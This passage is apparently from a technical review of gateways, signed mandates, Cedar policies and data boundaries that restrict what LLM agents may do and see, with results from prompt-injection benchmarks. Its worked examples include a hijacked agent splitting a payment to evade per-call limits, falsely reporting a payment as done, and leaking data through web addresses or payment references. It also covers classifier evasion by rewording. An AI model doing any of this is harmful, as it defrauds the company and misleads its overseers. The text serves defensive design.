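This binds the token identifier j to an agent u, action a, resource r, intent i and session s. The trust score θ is a running measure of the agent's behaviour, q is the time of issue, e the expiry and b the number of calls allowed. P lists the capabilities the agent must already hold, G lists the groups of capabilities it may not combine, and ρ refers to the log entry for the decision. Before forwarding a call, the gateway checks that the token has a valid signature, has not expired or been revoked, and has calls remaining. It also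 checks that the agent, action and resource match those in the token. In a sample banking policy, a token for sending money covers one call, lasts 30 seconds and requires the agent to have already obtained permission to look up the balance.

The engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

- The agent is not in quarantine.
- The capability is in the catalogue.
- Protected arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, have an acceptable source.
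- The policy permits the declared intent for that capability.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- All prerequisites are valid in the same session.
- The new token would not complete a forbidden combination.

The intent check gives less protection than its name suggests because the model supplies the intent. A hijacked agent can declare `pay_bill` for a fraudulent payment. The check on the recipient's source must then catch the payment, which it can do only if the policy marks the recipient as protected.

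The trust score starts at 0.8 by default and loses 30 per cent with every anomaly, including every denied call, whether the cause is an honest mistake or an attack. Three anomalies in a row bring it to 0.274, and the engine then revokes all the agent's authority. Each normal outcome closes 1 per cent of the gap between the score and 1. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for sending money, so under the default settings an agent with one denied call could not send money until it had completed 79 normal actions.

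Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacked cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, two collections of agent tasks with prompt injections. The table lists the results first without AgentCap, then with it.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | Fall in completed tasks when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
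| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

The reduction is large, but the two zeros are probably due partly to GPT-5.4 itself, because GPT-4o let some attacks through under the same policies. Some of those attacks were meant only to produce a misleading reply, which a check on tool calls can't stop. Others used arguments that the policy didn't protect or data fields that it hadn't labelled as untrusted. Each result also comes from a single run.

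The loss of useful work could be larger in practice. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao froze the AgentDojo policies before testing, but they wrote them from descriptions of the test tasks, and a company can't know every future task in advance. Even so, AgentCap's handwritten policies did better than those of Progent, a rival system that uses a model to generate a policy for each task. With GPT-4o and no attack, agents completed 78.35 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks under AgentCap and 68.04 per cent under Progent.

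A smaller staged test shows why limiting lifetime and number of calls is not enough. AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls, while a version with only those two limits let eight calls through before reaching its call limit. AgentCap was also fast, taking a median of 66.9 microseconds to issue a token and 79.9 to verify one, far below the 50-millisecond target that Bhattarai and Vu set for such checks.

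### Mandato: a mandate the principal signs

An AgentCap token proves that a policy allowed a call, but it doesn't show that anyone entitled to commit the company agreed to the policy. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, addresses this by modelling the agent's authority on the civil-law contract of mandate, under which one person acts in another's name. The principal signs a machine-readable document:

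M = (id, P, A, Σ, Γ, V, D, σ_P)

| Part | Meaning | For the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| id | Unique identifier | A contract number |
| P | Principal, tied to a verifiable identity | The finance director |
| A | Agent, identified by its key pair, deployment and model version | This installation with this model |
| Σ | Scope, a set of grants | Read invoices, prepare payments |
| Γ | Conditions on the circumstances | Office hours, for supplier payments only |
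| V | Period of validity | Until 31 December |
| D | Whether and how far the agent may delegate | To one further agent |
| σ_P | Principal's signature over all the other parts | The finance director's signature |

Each grant in Σ is a tuple g = (τ, Π, κ, q), where τ names a tool, Π sets conditions on its arguments and q is an optional quota, such as 20,000 euros a day. The oversight class κ determines whether a conforming call runs automatically, waits for a person's confirmation or always fails. The finance director's signature therefore covers her decision about which actions run unattended.

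Mandato enforces the mandate in a proxy between the agent and the MCP servers that provide the tools. The agent connects to the proxy as if it were the tool server, and the real servers accept connections only from the proxy. If the principal revokes the mandate, she signs the revocation too. A proxy whose revocation information is too old denies calls until it gets an update.

The proxy also logs every decision. It gives each record r_i a hash, a short fingerprint that depends on the record and on the previous fingerprint:

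h_i = H(h_{i−1} ∥ r_i)

The symbol ∥ means the two pieces are joined before H computes the hash. If someone changes record 40, its hash and all later ones no longer match. The company running the log could recompute them all, so Mandato periodically obtains a timestamp from an outside service. Racioppi concedes that an operator could still suppress records before the next timestamp.

Mandato is under construction and has no measured results, but Racioppi sets targets for it, including a log record for every call even when parts of the system fail.

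### What a delegate may receive

When an agent delegates part of its job to another, the second agent should receive only a subset of the first's authority. Mandato requires Σ′ ⊆ Σ, Γ′ ⊇ Γ and V′ ⊆ V, so the new mandate must have no wider scope, at least the same conditions and no longer validity. Any call that needed a person's confirmation must therefore still need it. AgentCap requires a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d, where d is the number of further delegations allowed, and its gateway checks every link back to the original token. Because AgentCap keeps the resource fixed, an agent with a token for all open invoices can't pass on authority for just one of them, as it could under Mandato.

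Suppose the accounts-payable agent can ask a supplier-records agent for help, and the second agent runs under an administrator's account. A forger sends an invoice with a notice that the supplier has changed banks. The first agent can't edit bank details, so it asks the second to "bring the record up to date", and the second agent changes them. Neither agent has exceeded its own permissions, but the supplier's next payment goes to the forger. Under the subset rule, the edit would fail because the first agent can't delegate authority it doesn't have.

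The rule helps only if the second agent uses the delegated authority. If it can also use the administrator's account, it is in the position of Hardy's compiler, with two sources of authority and a request from someone who lacks one of them. In AgentCap, a message from one agent to another carries no authority, but the receiving agent may use its own capabilities. A company therefore has to make sure that an agent working on delegated tasks doesn't also hold a broader credential.

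The subset rule does not limit the combined budget of several delegates. If the accounts-payable agent delegates to three others and gives each a limit of 20,000 euros a day, each limit satisfies the rule, but together they allow 60,000. The company must either divide the 20,000 among them or count all their drafts against one total. Racioppi lists how quotas interact with delegation as an open design question for Mandato. Evidence on delegation is also limited. AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to escalate delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session, but these were staged tests, and AgentDojo and InjecAgent do not measure delegation.

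### When an act outside the mandate still binds the company

A company's limit on its agent does not automatically protect the company against a seller who did not know about the limit. Suppose an agent may order office supplies for up to 5,000 euros, but a faulty rule lets it place an order for 8,000. Many legal systems protect a seller who had good reason to believe that a representative was authorised, even if the representative exceeded an internal limit. However, Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* notes that the law of delegation developed around human representatives, such as estate agents. In 2024 the UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting as a template for national legislation. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system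 for that purpose. The other party may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. Under that test, the 8,000-euro order would probably stand, but an order for 8,000 desks from a firm of twelve people might not.

The principal can also accept an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Mandato lets a principal later approve a denied or escalated action by adding a signed record to the log, without changing earlier entries. Racioppi cautions that it is not settled law that a signed mandate counts as a legal act of delegation. A company can reduce the uncertainty by showing the mandate to its suppliers, since a seller who has read a limit of 5,000 euros can hardly claim to have relied on a higher one.

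## Checking each proposed action before it runs

A company would rather stop an unauthorised order than argue afterwards about whether the order binds it. To do that, the company has to check each call before it runs, in the three phases that Bhattarai and Vu call propose, decide and execute. Suppose the accounts-payable agent has read invoice 2207 and is about to prepare a payment of 4,200 euros to a paper supplier.

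### Propose: what the gateway receives

Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a commercial check of this kind. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its full release on 3 March. The agent's request reaches AgentCore's gateway as an MCP message:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": "call-17",
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "Payables___prepare_payment",
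    "arguments": {
      "invoiceId": "2207",
      "amountCents": 420000,
      "currency": "EUR"
    }
  }
}
```

The request also carries the agent's access token. A connector is the code that translates a raw tool call into the terms the rules use. It turns the message and the token into a question for the policy engine: may this principal perform this action on this resource in these circumstances? AgentCore's gateway does this translation itself. AWS's *Policy Overview* works through the mapping for a refund tool, and the payment would come out like this:

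| Part of the question | Where it comes from | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The `sub` field of the token | `OAuthUser::"ap-agent"` |
| Action | The tool's name | `Action::"Payables___prepare_payment"` |
| Resource | The gateway that received the call | `Gateway::"payables"` |
| Context | The arguments | Invoice 2207, 420,000 cents, EUR |

The principal comes from a token that the model cannot alter. The model wrote the arguments, and a malicious invoice may have influenced them, so the rules have to restrict each one to acceptable values.

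ToolHive also uses Cedar for MCP calls but translates them differently, treating the tool as the resource, according to Stacklok's *Authorization policy reference*. The Cedar rule for the supplier mandate made the invoice the resource, which neither product does. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, AgentCore customers also cannot define new entity types, and the only facts a rule can use about a tool call are the call's own arguments. A plain Cedar rule in AgentCore therefore can't compare an account number with the supplier's record, or look up how much the agent has already prepared.

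If the company added an argument called `preparedToday`, the model would supply the number meant to limit it. It is better to leave the bank account number out of the call, as in the message above, and have the payment tool look it up in the supplier register. The daily and per-invoice totals need rules that refer to past events, which AgentCore supports through a separate kind of condition.

The connector must also interpret a call in the same way as the tool that will run it. If the amount arrived as the text "4.200", one program might read it as 4.2 euros and another, with German settings, as 4,200. Sending the amount as a whole number of cents avoids the problem. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) takes a more general approach, converting each proposal to a standard form before the decision. In one example, three versions of the same email request differ in field order, an extra space or an empty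 field. All three reduce to the same string, so they get the same answer if the policy and recorded state are unchanged. The tool should also receive the standard form, in case the conversion removed something that would have changed what the tool did.

### Decide: four calls and a rule set

Cedar allows an action only if a permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does, so an engine with no policies refuses everything, as AWS's *Policy authoring guide* notes. The order of the policies doesn't matter.

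An illustrative set for the accounts-payable agent needs two permits and one forbid. The names are shorter than real AWS identifiers.

```
permit (
  principal == AgentCore::OAuthUser::"ap-agent",
  action in [AgentCore::Action::"Payables___read_invoice",
             AgentCore::Action::"Payables___read_order"],
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"payables"
);

permit (
  principal == AgentCore::OAuthUser::"ap-agent",
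  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payables___prepare_payment",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"payables"
)
when {
  context.input.currency == "EUR" &&
  context.input.amountCents > 0 &&
  context.input.amountCents <= 500000
};

forbid (
  principal == AgentCore::OAuthUser::"ap-agent",
  action in [AgentCore::Action::"Payables___release_payment",
             AgentCore::Action::"Payables___create_supplier",
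             AgentCore::Action::"Payables___edit_supplier"],
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"payables"
);
```

The last column of the next table covers the earlier example of a colleague who adds a broad permit for all finance agents. Here, the permit applies to every payment tool.

| Proposed call | Matching policy | Answer | Answer after the broad permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare 4,200 euros | Second permit | Allow | Allow |
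| Prepare 6,000 euros | None | Deny | Allow |
| Release a payment | Forbid | Deny | Deny |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Forbid | Deny | Deny |

The forbid policy keeps the agent away from releases and bank details, but the 5,000-euro limit disappears. It was only a condition of one permit, and the new permit doesn't have it. To make the limit survive such changes, the company has to state it as a prohibition as well:

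```
forbid (
  principal == AgentCore::OAuthUser::"ap-agent",
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payables___prepare_payment",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"payables"
)
unless {
  context.input.currency == "EUR" &&
  context.input.amountCents > 0 &&
  context.input.amountCents <= 500000
};
```

The drawback is that a permit can no longer make an exception. To give one supplier a limit of 8,000 euros, the company must edit the prohibition itself.

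Cedar returns only allow or deny. Some other engines can also hold a call, an outcome Fatmi labels "DEFER". With Cedar, making the preparation and release of a payment separate steps has a similar effect.

### Execute, or tell the agent why not

If the answer is allow, the gateway sends the call to the payment tool and returns the tool's output to the agent. If it is deny, the tool never receives the call. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* shows that, for a call like the 6,000-euro payment, the agent receives an ordinary tool result marked as an error, with the explanation "No policy applies to the request (denied by default)." This text is added to the model's context, and the model decides what to do next.

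A sensible agent would report that the invoice needs human attention. But it might also try two payments of 3,000 euros, which these policies would allow because they check each call separately. A more detailed message, such as "the limit is 5,000 euros", would help an honest agent explain the problem, but it would also help a hijacked agent choose its next amount. The company can usually include such details anyway, since the limits should hold even against someone who knows them. If the error is vague, the agent may mistake the refusal for a temporary fault and keep retrying.

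AgentCore also prevents some refusals by hiding tools that the policies would always refuse. The gateway leaves them out when the agent requests a list of tools. The accounts-payable agent would see the tool for preparing payments, since some amounts pass, but not the one for releasing them. A malicious invoice could still mention a hidden tool's name, so AWS overstates the protection when it argues that a model cannot try to call a tool it doesn't know exists. The gateway would refuse that call anyway, and the shorter list mainly saves agents that are working as intended from wasted attempts.

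### What the authorization theorem guarantees

Bhattarai and Vu's theorem describes this sequence in general terms. They define a finite action calculus F = (A, T, P, σ). A is the finite set of action types, T the system of types for their parameters, and P the set of policy conditions. The authorization function σ takes a proposed action and gives one of two answers:

σ(a, params, ctx) ∈ {allow, deny}

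Here a is the action, params are its parameters, and ctx is the context, such as whose session it is. The theorem rules out any action that is outside A or for which σ returns deny, provided that σ is implemented correctly and every call passes through it.

Bhattarai and Vu argue that persuasive text cannot influence σ. It can't change the function, but it can influence the parameters, because the model writes them. An attacker who controls the model can therefore bring about any action in this set:

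R = {(a, params) : σ(a, params, ctx) = allow}

The theorem limits the attacker to R, but R can include a payment for a forged invoice. The theorem also does not cover what the agent tells people. After a refusal, the agent could still assure the accounts department that it had prepared the payment. Bhattarai and Vu therefore call their result an authorization guarantee, not a behavioural one.

Other code besides the rules must also be implemented correctly. In their design, the trusted part includes the parser that reads proposals, the policy engine, the adapters that turn approved actions into real tool calls, the software that labels data, and the log. Even if the rules were perfect, an adapter could defeat them by sending a "prepare" action to the release function.

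A finite list of action types can also fail to limit the model if one of the types is too broad. An action type called "run command", with free text as its parameter, would let the model do almost anything the computer can do. Bhattarai and Vu exclude such open-ended execution. They answer the objection that this is too restrictive by pointing out that a company can add an action type for any legitimate task. That is easy for an agent that pays suppliers, but a coding agent would need many more action types, and some of its useful work consists of writing and running new programs.

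Complete mediation depends on which requests the product checks as well as on how the company connects its systems. AgentCore applies policies to MCP tools, but MCP servers can also offer resources, such as documents, and the gateway always allows requests for those. If the company published its invoices as resources, the permit for reading invoices would have no effect on who could fetch them.

Tools can block routes that bypass the gateway by rejecting any call that lacks its signed approval. Fatmi tested this on a prototype, and none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool succeeded. However, Fatmi also reports "executor coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation, which by the paper's definition would mean that seven in 10,000 execution attempts ran without a valid approval. Fatmi attributes the gap to injected faults and deliberately malformed requests, but this does not reconcile the two results.

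### Checks inside the agent's program

A gateway checks calls on their way to the tools. Another option is to run the check inside the program that hosts the model, where more information is available. In June 2026, Microsoft presented the Agent Control Specification, an open format for doing this in the same way across different agent frameworks. A file called a manifest states which policies apply at which of eight points:

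- when the agent starts
- when user input arrives
- before and after each call to the model
- before and after each tool call
- before the final response leaves
- when the agent shuts down

At each point, the host program supplies a snapshot of what the policy may need, such as the user's role, earlier tool calls and the sensitivity of the data read so far. The policy returns allow, warn, deny or escalate. In Microsoft's example, a policy written in the language Rego checks the recipient before each `send_email` call and stops an email agent from writing to anyone outside the company. Programs written in Python or in JavaScript running on Node can load the same manifest and get the same result.

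This design could handle several rules that AgentCore's plain policies can't. The host could put the day's total and the supplier's registered account in the snapshot, and the policy could compare them with the call. But the host also has to enforce the policy's decision. If a programmer adds a tool and forgets to call the check before running it, the tool runs unchecked. The specification requires the host to deny an action when a policy or its evidence fails, but that rule applies only after the host requests a decision. Microsoft's example used a beta version, 0.3.1, and the presentation included no measurements of security or speed.

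*Cedar Authorization* describes a similar check for agents built with the Strands Agents framework. The check refuses all tool calls if it can't establish the user's identity. As with a gateway, scripts that the agent writes and runs could bypass the check unless something else blocks them.

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe software for agents that work on a user's own computer. Its decision function returns allow, prompt or deny, where prompt means that the host asks for confirmation. It goes through several layers and stops at the first one that settles the matter:

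1. Deny actions on a fixed list of unsafe operations.
2. In read-only mode, deny any tool that can change something.
3. Deny whatever the restrictions for this particular run exclude.
4. Go through the host's rules in order and apply the first that matches.
5. Do the same with the rules of the current mode.
6. If nothing has matched, prompt if the tool's description requires confirmation, and otherwise allow.

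The fourth step makes the order of rules important. The agent can release a payment if "allow all payment tools" comes before "deny releases", but not if the order is reversed. Cedar would deny the release in either order. Anyone adding a rule to Agentao's host rules therefore has to read all the rules above it.

The sixth step is riskier because a known tool that no rule mentions will run without confirmation unless somebody marked it as needing confirmation. If an update added an unmarked tool for merging supplier records, the agent could use it at once, except in a mode that prevents changes. Jin and colleagues call the procedure conservative, and Agentao does reject malformed calls and unknown tools, but default deny would also block known tools that no rule mentions. That might be too disruptive for an assistant that edits a programmer's own files, but a payment agent should have a final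 host rule that denies anything the earlier rules don't cover.

Agentao sends the model one message when an action is denied and a different one when a person declines to confirm it. The model can then propose something else, up to a fixed number of rounds. Jin and colleagues do not claim a formal safety guarantee, and they count the host and Agentao's own enforcement code among the parts one has to trust.

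### ActGov: what a check costs in finished work

All these designs need rules, and a company with many agents and hundreds of tools would have to write many of them. Progent (2025) was an early attempt to automate writing them. It expresses an agent's permissions as rules over tool names and arguments, and uses a solver to check whether a change to the rules widens or narrows those permissions. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) extended the approach to rules about the circumstances of a call, such as where an argument came from or what the agent did before.

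ActGov first reduces each tool call to a fixed set of records, each with a limited number of possible values. Code fills in some of them, such as whether the tool sends data outside. A language model fills in others, such as whether a recipient came from the user, a trusted document or injected text. A third kind combines the first two with logical operations. The rules use only these records, and they define which tools the user's task permits, what is never allowed, and what needs a further condition or approval.

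Before deployment, a model proposes rules based on tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and records of attacks. A solver then checks the rules against fixed safety requirements. For a requirement A, it looks for a set of records r and a verdict v that satisfy:

Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

The solver searches for a case in which r contains only permitted values, the policy P produces verdict v, and the requirement fails. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. Once the solver finds no such case for any requirement, an administrator reviews the rules and ActGov locks them for use.

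Zhang and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer collection in which agents often have to follow legitimate instructions from outside material. They built the rules from half of the attack cases and tested them on the other half. Each cell gives the percentage without a defence, then with Progent, then with ActGov.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed without an attack |
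|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, Qwen3.6-flash | 4.6 / 1.1 / 0.4 | 66.7 / 15.0 / 66.7 |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 8.6 / 1.4 / 0.7 | 76.7 / 21.7 / 60.0 |
| AgentDyn, MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.6 / 2.9 / 0.4 | 65.0 / 20.0 / 61.7 |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 11.1 / 1.8 / 0.7 | 46.7 / 3.3 / 43.3 |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-flash | 6.9 / 0.4 / 0 | 85.7 / 65.3 / 71.4 |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1 / 0.8 / 0 | 87.8 / 81.6 / 75.5 |
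| AgentDojo, MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.1 / 0.2 / 0 | 85.7 / 51.0 / 73.5 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 3.6 / 0 / 0 | 65.3 / 38.8 / 61.2 |

ActGov stopped nearly all the attacks. On AgentDyn, only two out of 280 (0.7 per cent) succeeded. When there was no attack, ActGov reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by between 0 and 16.7 percentage points. The reduction was larger during attacks. With DeepSeek-v4-pro on AgentDyn, agents under attack completed 72.9 per cent of user tasks without a defence and 51.1 per cent with ActGov.

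The comparison with Progent favours ActGov because ActGov was prepared using cases from the same collections as the test, with 10 rounds of revision by GPT-5.5 and human review. Even so, Progent completed more tasks in one of the eight settings. Two stricter systems, CaMeL and ACE, stopped every attack on AgentDyn but completed none of the user tasks, so they would look like the best choice if only attacks were measured.

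The test cases were also less new than they might seem, because Zhang and colleagues divided pairs of user tasks and attacks, so the same user task can appear in both halves. In a separate test, again with DeepSeek-v4-pro, they used rules built from AgentDojo on AgentDyn. No attack succeeded, but when there was no attack, agents completed only 10 per cent of tasks, compared with 60 per cent under rules built for AgentDyn. Using AgentDyn's rules on AgentDojo reduced completion there from 75.5 to 22.4 per cent. Completion may have fallen because 11 of the 19 rules that Zhang and colleagues list apply to only one of the two collections, including one that blocks an unnecessary balance check before a bill payment. A company whose agent's work changes would have to rebuild its rules or accept many refusals.

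ActGov's final decision is deterministic once the records exist, but a model produces some of those records. If the model labels an attacker's account number as the user's own choice, the rules will apply the wrong label. Rules that depend on such records therefore don't meet Bhattarai and Vu's condition that the check contain no language model. The solver's proof wouldn't catch the error because it covers the rules, not the accuracy of the labels.

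Zhang and colleagues say that ActGov adds little delay, because the solver runs before deployment, but they report no timings. Applying fixed rules is fast. Fatmi's prototype took a median of 2.24 milliseconds to standardise a call, decide on it and record it, and under 10 milliseconds in 95 per cent of cases. These timings come from one workstation and exclude language model calls. ActGov needs a model to fill in some records, which probably takes far longer than applying the rules.

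### Where a classifier fits

A classifier is a model trained to sort its input into categories, such as ordinary text and a likely prompt injection. It can catch problems that a rule on amounts and recipients would miss, such as an invoice that tells the reader to ignore earlier instructions, even if the resulting payment is only 400 euros. But Microsoft notes that classifiers often receive isolated text, without information about which tool is about to run or what data the agent has read.

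A classifier and rules can work together if the classifier supplies evidence and the rules determine the decision. In Microsoft's specification, classifier results appear in a field called `annotations` beside the tool's arguments. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a similar feature, in which a permit or forbid policy can use a score for prompt attacks or unsafe content. Such policies need Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar, because plain Cedar cannot request the score.

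The rule can be exact even when the score is wrong. "Deny if the score is above 0.8" always allows an invoice that scores 0.79, but the classifier assigns that score using patterns it learned from examples. An attacker can reword the invoice until its score falls below the threshold. Bhattarai and Vu find this weakness in all learned filters.

Like the model that judges vague clauses, the classifier should only be able to block calls, so its score should be used in a forbid policy. If a permit policy relied on the score alone, an attacker who fooled the classifier could make any call that no forbid policy blocks.

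False alarms also limit how much a company can expect from a classifier. Suppose three of the month's 3,000 invoices contain an attack, and the classifier catches 90 per cent of attacks but also flags 1 per cent of harmless invoices. It would flag about 30 harmless invoices and, on average, 2.7 malicious ones. Raising the threshold for flagging an invoice would reduce the false alarms but let more attacks through.

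## Limiting what an agent may observe

The gateway has to check the data returned to an agent as well as the agent's requests. When the accounts-payable agent proposes a payment, the call includes the amount and currency, but a request to read invoice 2207 contains little more than the invoice number. The returned record might include a manager's note about a legal dispute with the supplier. Once that note is in the model's context, it can influence every later call and appear in anything the agent writes.

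### How data gets out again

Agents often pass on more data than a job requires. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) found that 81 to 88 per cent of tool calls by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B included sensitive data that the tool didn't need. With explicit privacy instructions, the figure was still 36 to 76 per cent. These models are old, and current ones may share less unneeded data.

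An attacker can exploit this kind of leak to steal data. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that lead the agent to send the private data out. His example is a server that connected agents to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The agent could read private code and public problem reports, which anyone can file, and it could publish proposed changes. An attacker could therefore file a report instructing the agent to publish private code in a proposed change.

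Willison later described how the security firm PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's programming tool, in a similar way. PromptArmor put the instructions on a web page in one-pixel type. The agent collected credentials and code from the user's files and sent them out by opening a malicious site in a browser. An agent can therefore leak data without an email tool, since any web address it opens can contain stolen text.

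The accounts-payable agent reads both confidential purchase orders and invoices that anyone can send. It can't write to suppliers, but it can still disclose information through payments, which usually carry a reference text that appears on the recipient's bank statement. An attacker could send an invoice that tells the agent to put a competitor's prices in that field, and the clerk who releases the payment may not notice. The company can prevent this by having the payment tool, rather than the agent, fill in the field with the invoice number.

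Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95 per cent of such attacks and advises users to avoid the combination altogether. But an agent that answers suppliers' emails has to read untrusted content and send messages outside the company, so the company can only limit the private data the agent sees.

### From the query to the cleaned response

In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe a boundary that limits reading in this way. They call it Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE) because it works outside the agent's reasoning. They work for Redpanda Data, a software company with its own production version, but their results come from a simpler prototype that they have released. They say that OBPE selectively changes the records a tool returns, whereas AgentCore's documented policies don't.

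Suppose several companies in a group share an accounting system, and the agent works for one called North. The agent requests all open or overdue invoices.

1. The boundary narrows the query before the accounting system receives it. Here it adds the condition that the invoice belongs to North and a limit of 100 records.
2. It filters the records that come back. This removes other companies' invoices even if the accounting system can't apply the condition itself.
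3. It removes every field that isn't on a list of permitted ones, so the manager's note disappears.
4. It masks values in the fields that remain. It can hide a whole email address, or search free text for strings that look like passwords.
5. It cleans the rest of the response, such as error messages that could reveal the policy's reasons.

Leaving out a formatting step, the agent receives

E = Sanitize(μ(Project_F(Filter_φ(B(ρ)))))

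where ρ is the narrowed request, B(ρ) the accounting system's raw response, φ the test that each record must pass, F the list of permitted fields and μ the masking. Filtering comes before the removal of fields because φ may need a field that the agent can't see. A policy could, for example, keep only the invoices that a certain manager approved without showing the agent who approved them.

The connector should narrow the query to (open OR overdue) AND North. If it only added "AND North" to the end, many systems would read the query as open OR (overdue AND North) and return every company's open invoices. OBPE requires the connector to refuse the call if it can't combine the conditions correctly.

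The stages also differ in how much they guarantee. If the boundary removes a field or masks all of it, the value is certain to be absent from that response. Searching free text for patterns can't guarantee this, because the search will miss a password in an unusual format.

Filtering can also lead to the double payment that Song warns about if it hides an earlier payment of the same invoice by another company in the group. A warning that the list is incomplete would help, but it would also reveal that hidden records exist.

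### A ceiling that only the data owner can raise

OBPE separates the rules for the data from the rules for a particular agent. The data owner for the accounting records sets the most that any agent may receive. A second policy for the accounts-payable agent can lower that limit but can't raise it.

| | Owner's policy | Agent's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Every company's invoices | North's invoices | North's invoices |
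| Most records per call | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Fields | Number, supplier, amount, approver | Number, supplier, amount, bank account | Number, supplier, amount |

The agent's policy lists the bank account, but the agent doesn't receive it because the owner never granted it. Millstone and colleagues write the rule as

T(Π_{S,A}) ⊆ T(Π_S)

Here Π_S is the plan under the owner's policy alone, Π_{S,A} is the plan under the owner's and the agent's policies together, and T(Π) is the set of exchanges that plan Π allows. The proof assumes correct connectors and complete mediation, among other conditions. The company can then let a developer adjust the agent's policy without worrying that a mistake will expose more than the owner intended.

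An agent without its own policy gets all the access the owner's ceiling allows, so the owner has to set that ceiling for the least trustworthy agent. For the same reason, the platform, not the call, must supply the agent's identity. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could escape its narrower policy by giving another name. The rule also doesn't protect the agent's policy from careless additions. Adding a second permit that covers all companies' invoices could undo the restriction to North, much as the broad permit for finance agents removed the 5,000-euro limit.

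### Prompt rules with and without the boundary

Millstone and colleagues tested the prototype on imitations of Jira, which companies use to track tasks and software faults, and ServiceNow, which handles requests to IT departments. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. They ran each of 71 tasks three times under each of 17 combinations of model and protection, for a total of 3,621 trials.

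A trial counts as a trace failure if the logs show that protected data entered the model's context, that the final answer contained an exact protected value, or that a forbidden change took effect. Safe-useful completion requires the agent to avoid all three failures, make the expected kind of tool call, and finish the allowed work without revealing a protected fact through paraphrase. A language model judges whether the agent finished the work and whether it revealed anything protected.

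| Share of trials, all four models | No rules | Six rules in the prompt | Prompt rules and boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe-useful completion | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

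With the prompt rules, the agents revealed much less in their answers but read almost as much protected data as before. The boundary stopped them from reading it.

A trial fails the safe-useful completion measure as soon as protected data enters the agent's context, even if the agent never repeats it, so the measure favours the boundary by definition. A company that cares only about what finally leaks or changes would see a smaller benefit, because prompt rules alone had already reduced exact disclosures to 3.7 per cent and forbidden effects to 5.5 per cent. The value of the remaining improvement depends on how likely the data is to leak later.

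A separate test suggests that the risk is considerable. Claude Opus 4.7 acted as the attacker on 20 tasks, trying to extract protected data, and could change its approach after each reply. One judge found that agents with only prompt rules revealed protected facts in 39 of 230 final answers, compared with 3 of 226 when they also had the boundary. A second judge counted 34 and 6.

The percentages in the table give more weight to scenarios with many similar tasks. The 71 tasks belong to 35 scenarios, of which 23 contain a single task and the largest contains 12. Millstone and colleagues therefore also compared each task with and without the boundary, averaged the differences within each scenario and gave every scenario equal weight. By this measure, the boundary reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). It raised safe-useful completion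 by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2), or by 19.1 points (6.9 to 32.2) according to the second judge. Leaving out 116 trials affected by a query fault in the imitation systems barely changes these estimates. No person checked the judges' decisions, and the second judge, GPT-5, was also one of the models under test.

Millstone and colleagues added controls one at a time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find out which ones mattered. Record controls refuse calls, narrow queries and filter records.

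| Controls | No trace failure | Task fulfilled | Safe-useful completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record controls | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| Also removing fields | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| Also masking whole fields and guarding writes | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| Also masking patterns in free text | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

Choosing the right records left more than half the trials unprotected because a permitted record can contain a forbidden field. With each scenario weighted equally, the last three steps reduced the failure rate by another 9.9, 7.8 and 11.5 percentage points. Pattern masking thus contributed at least as much as the other steps, although it has the weakest guarantee. The 100 per cent result shows only that the patterns matched every secret in this test.

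### Why there is no false-denial rate

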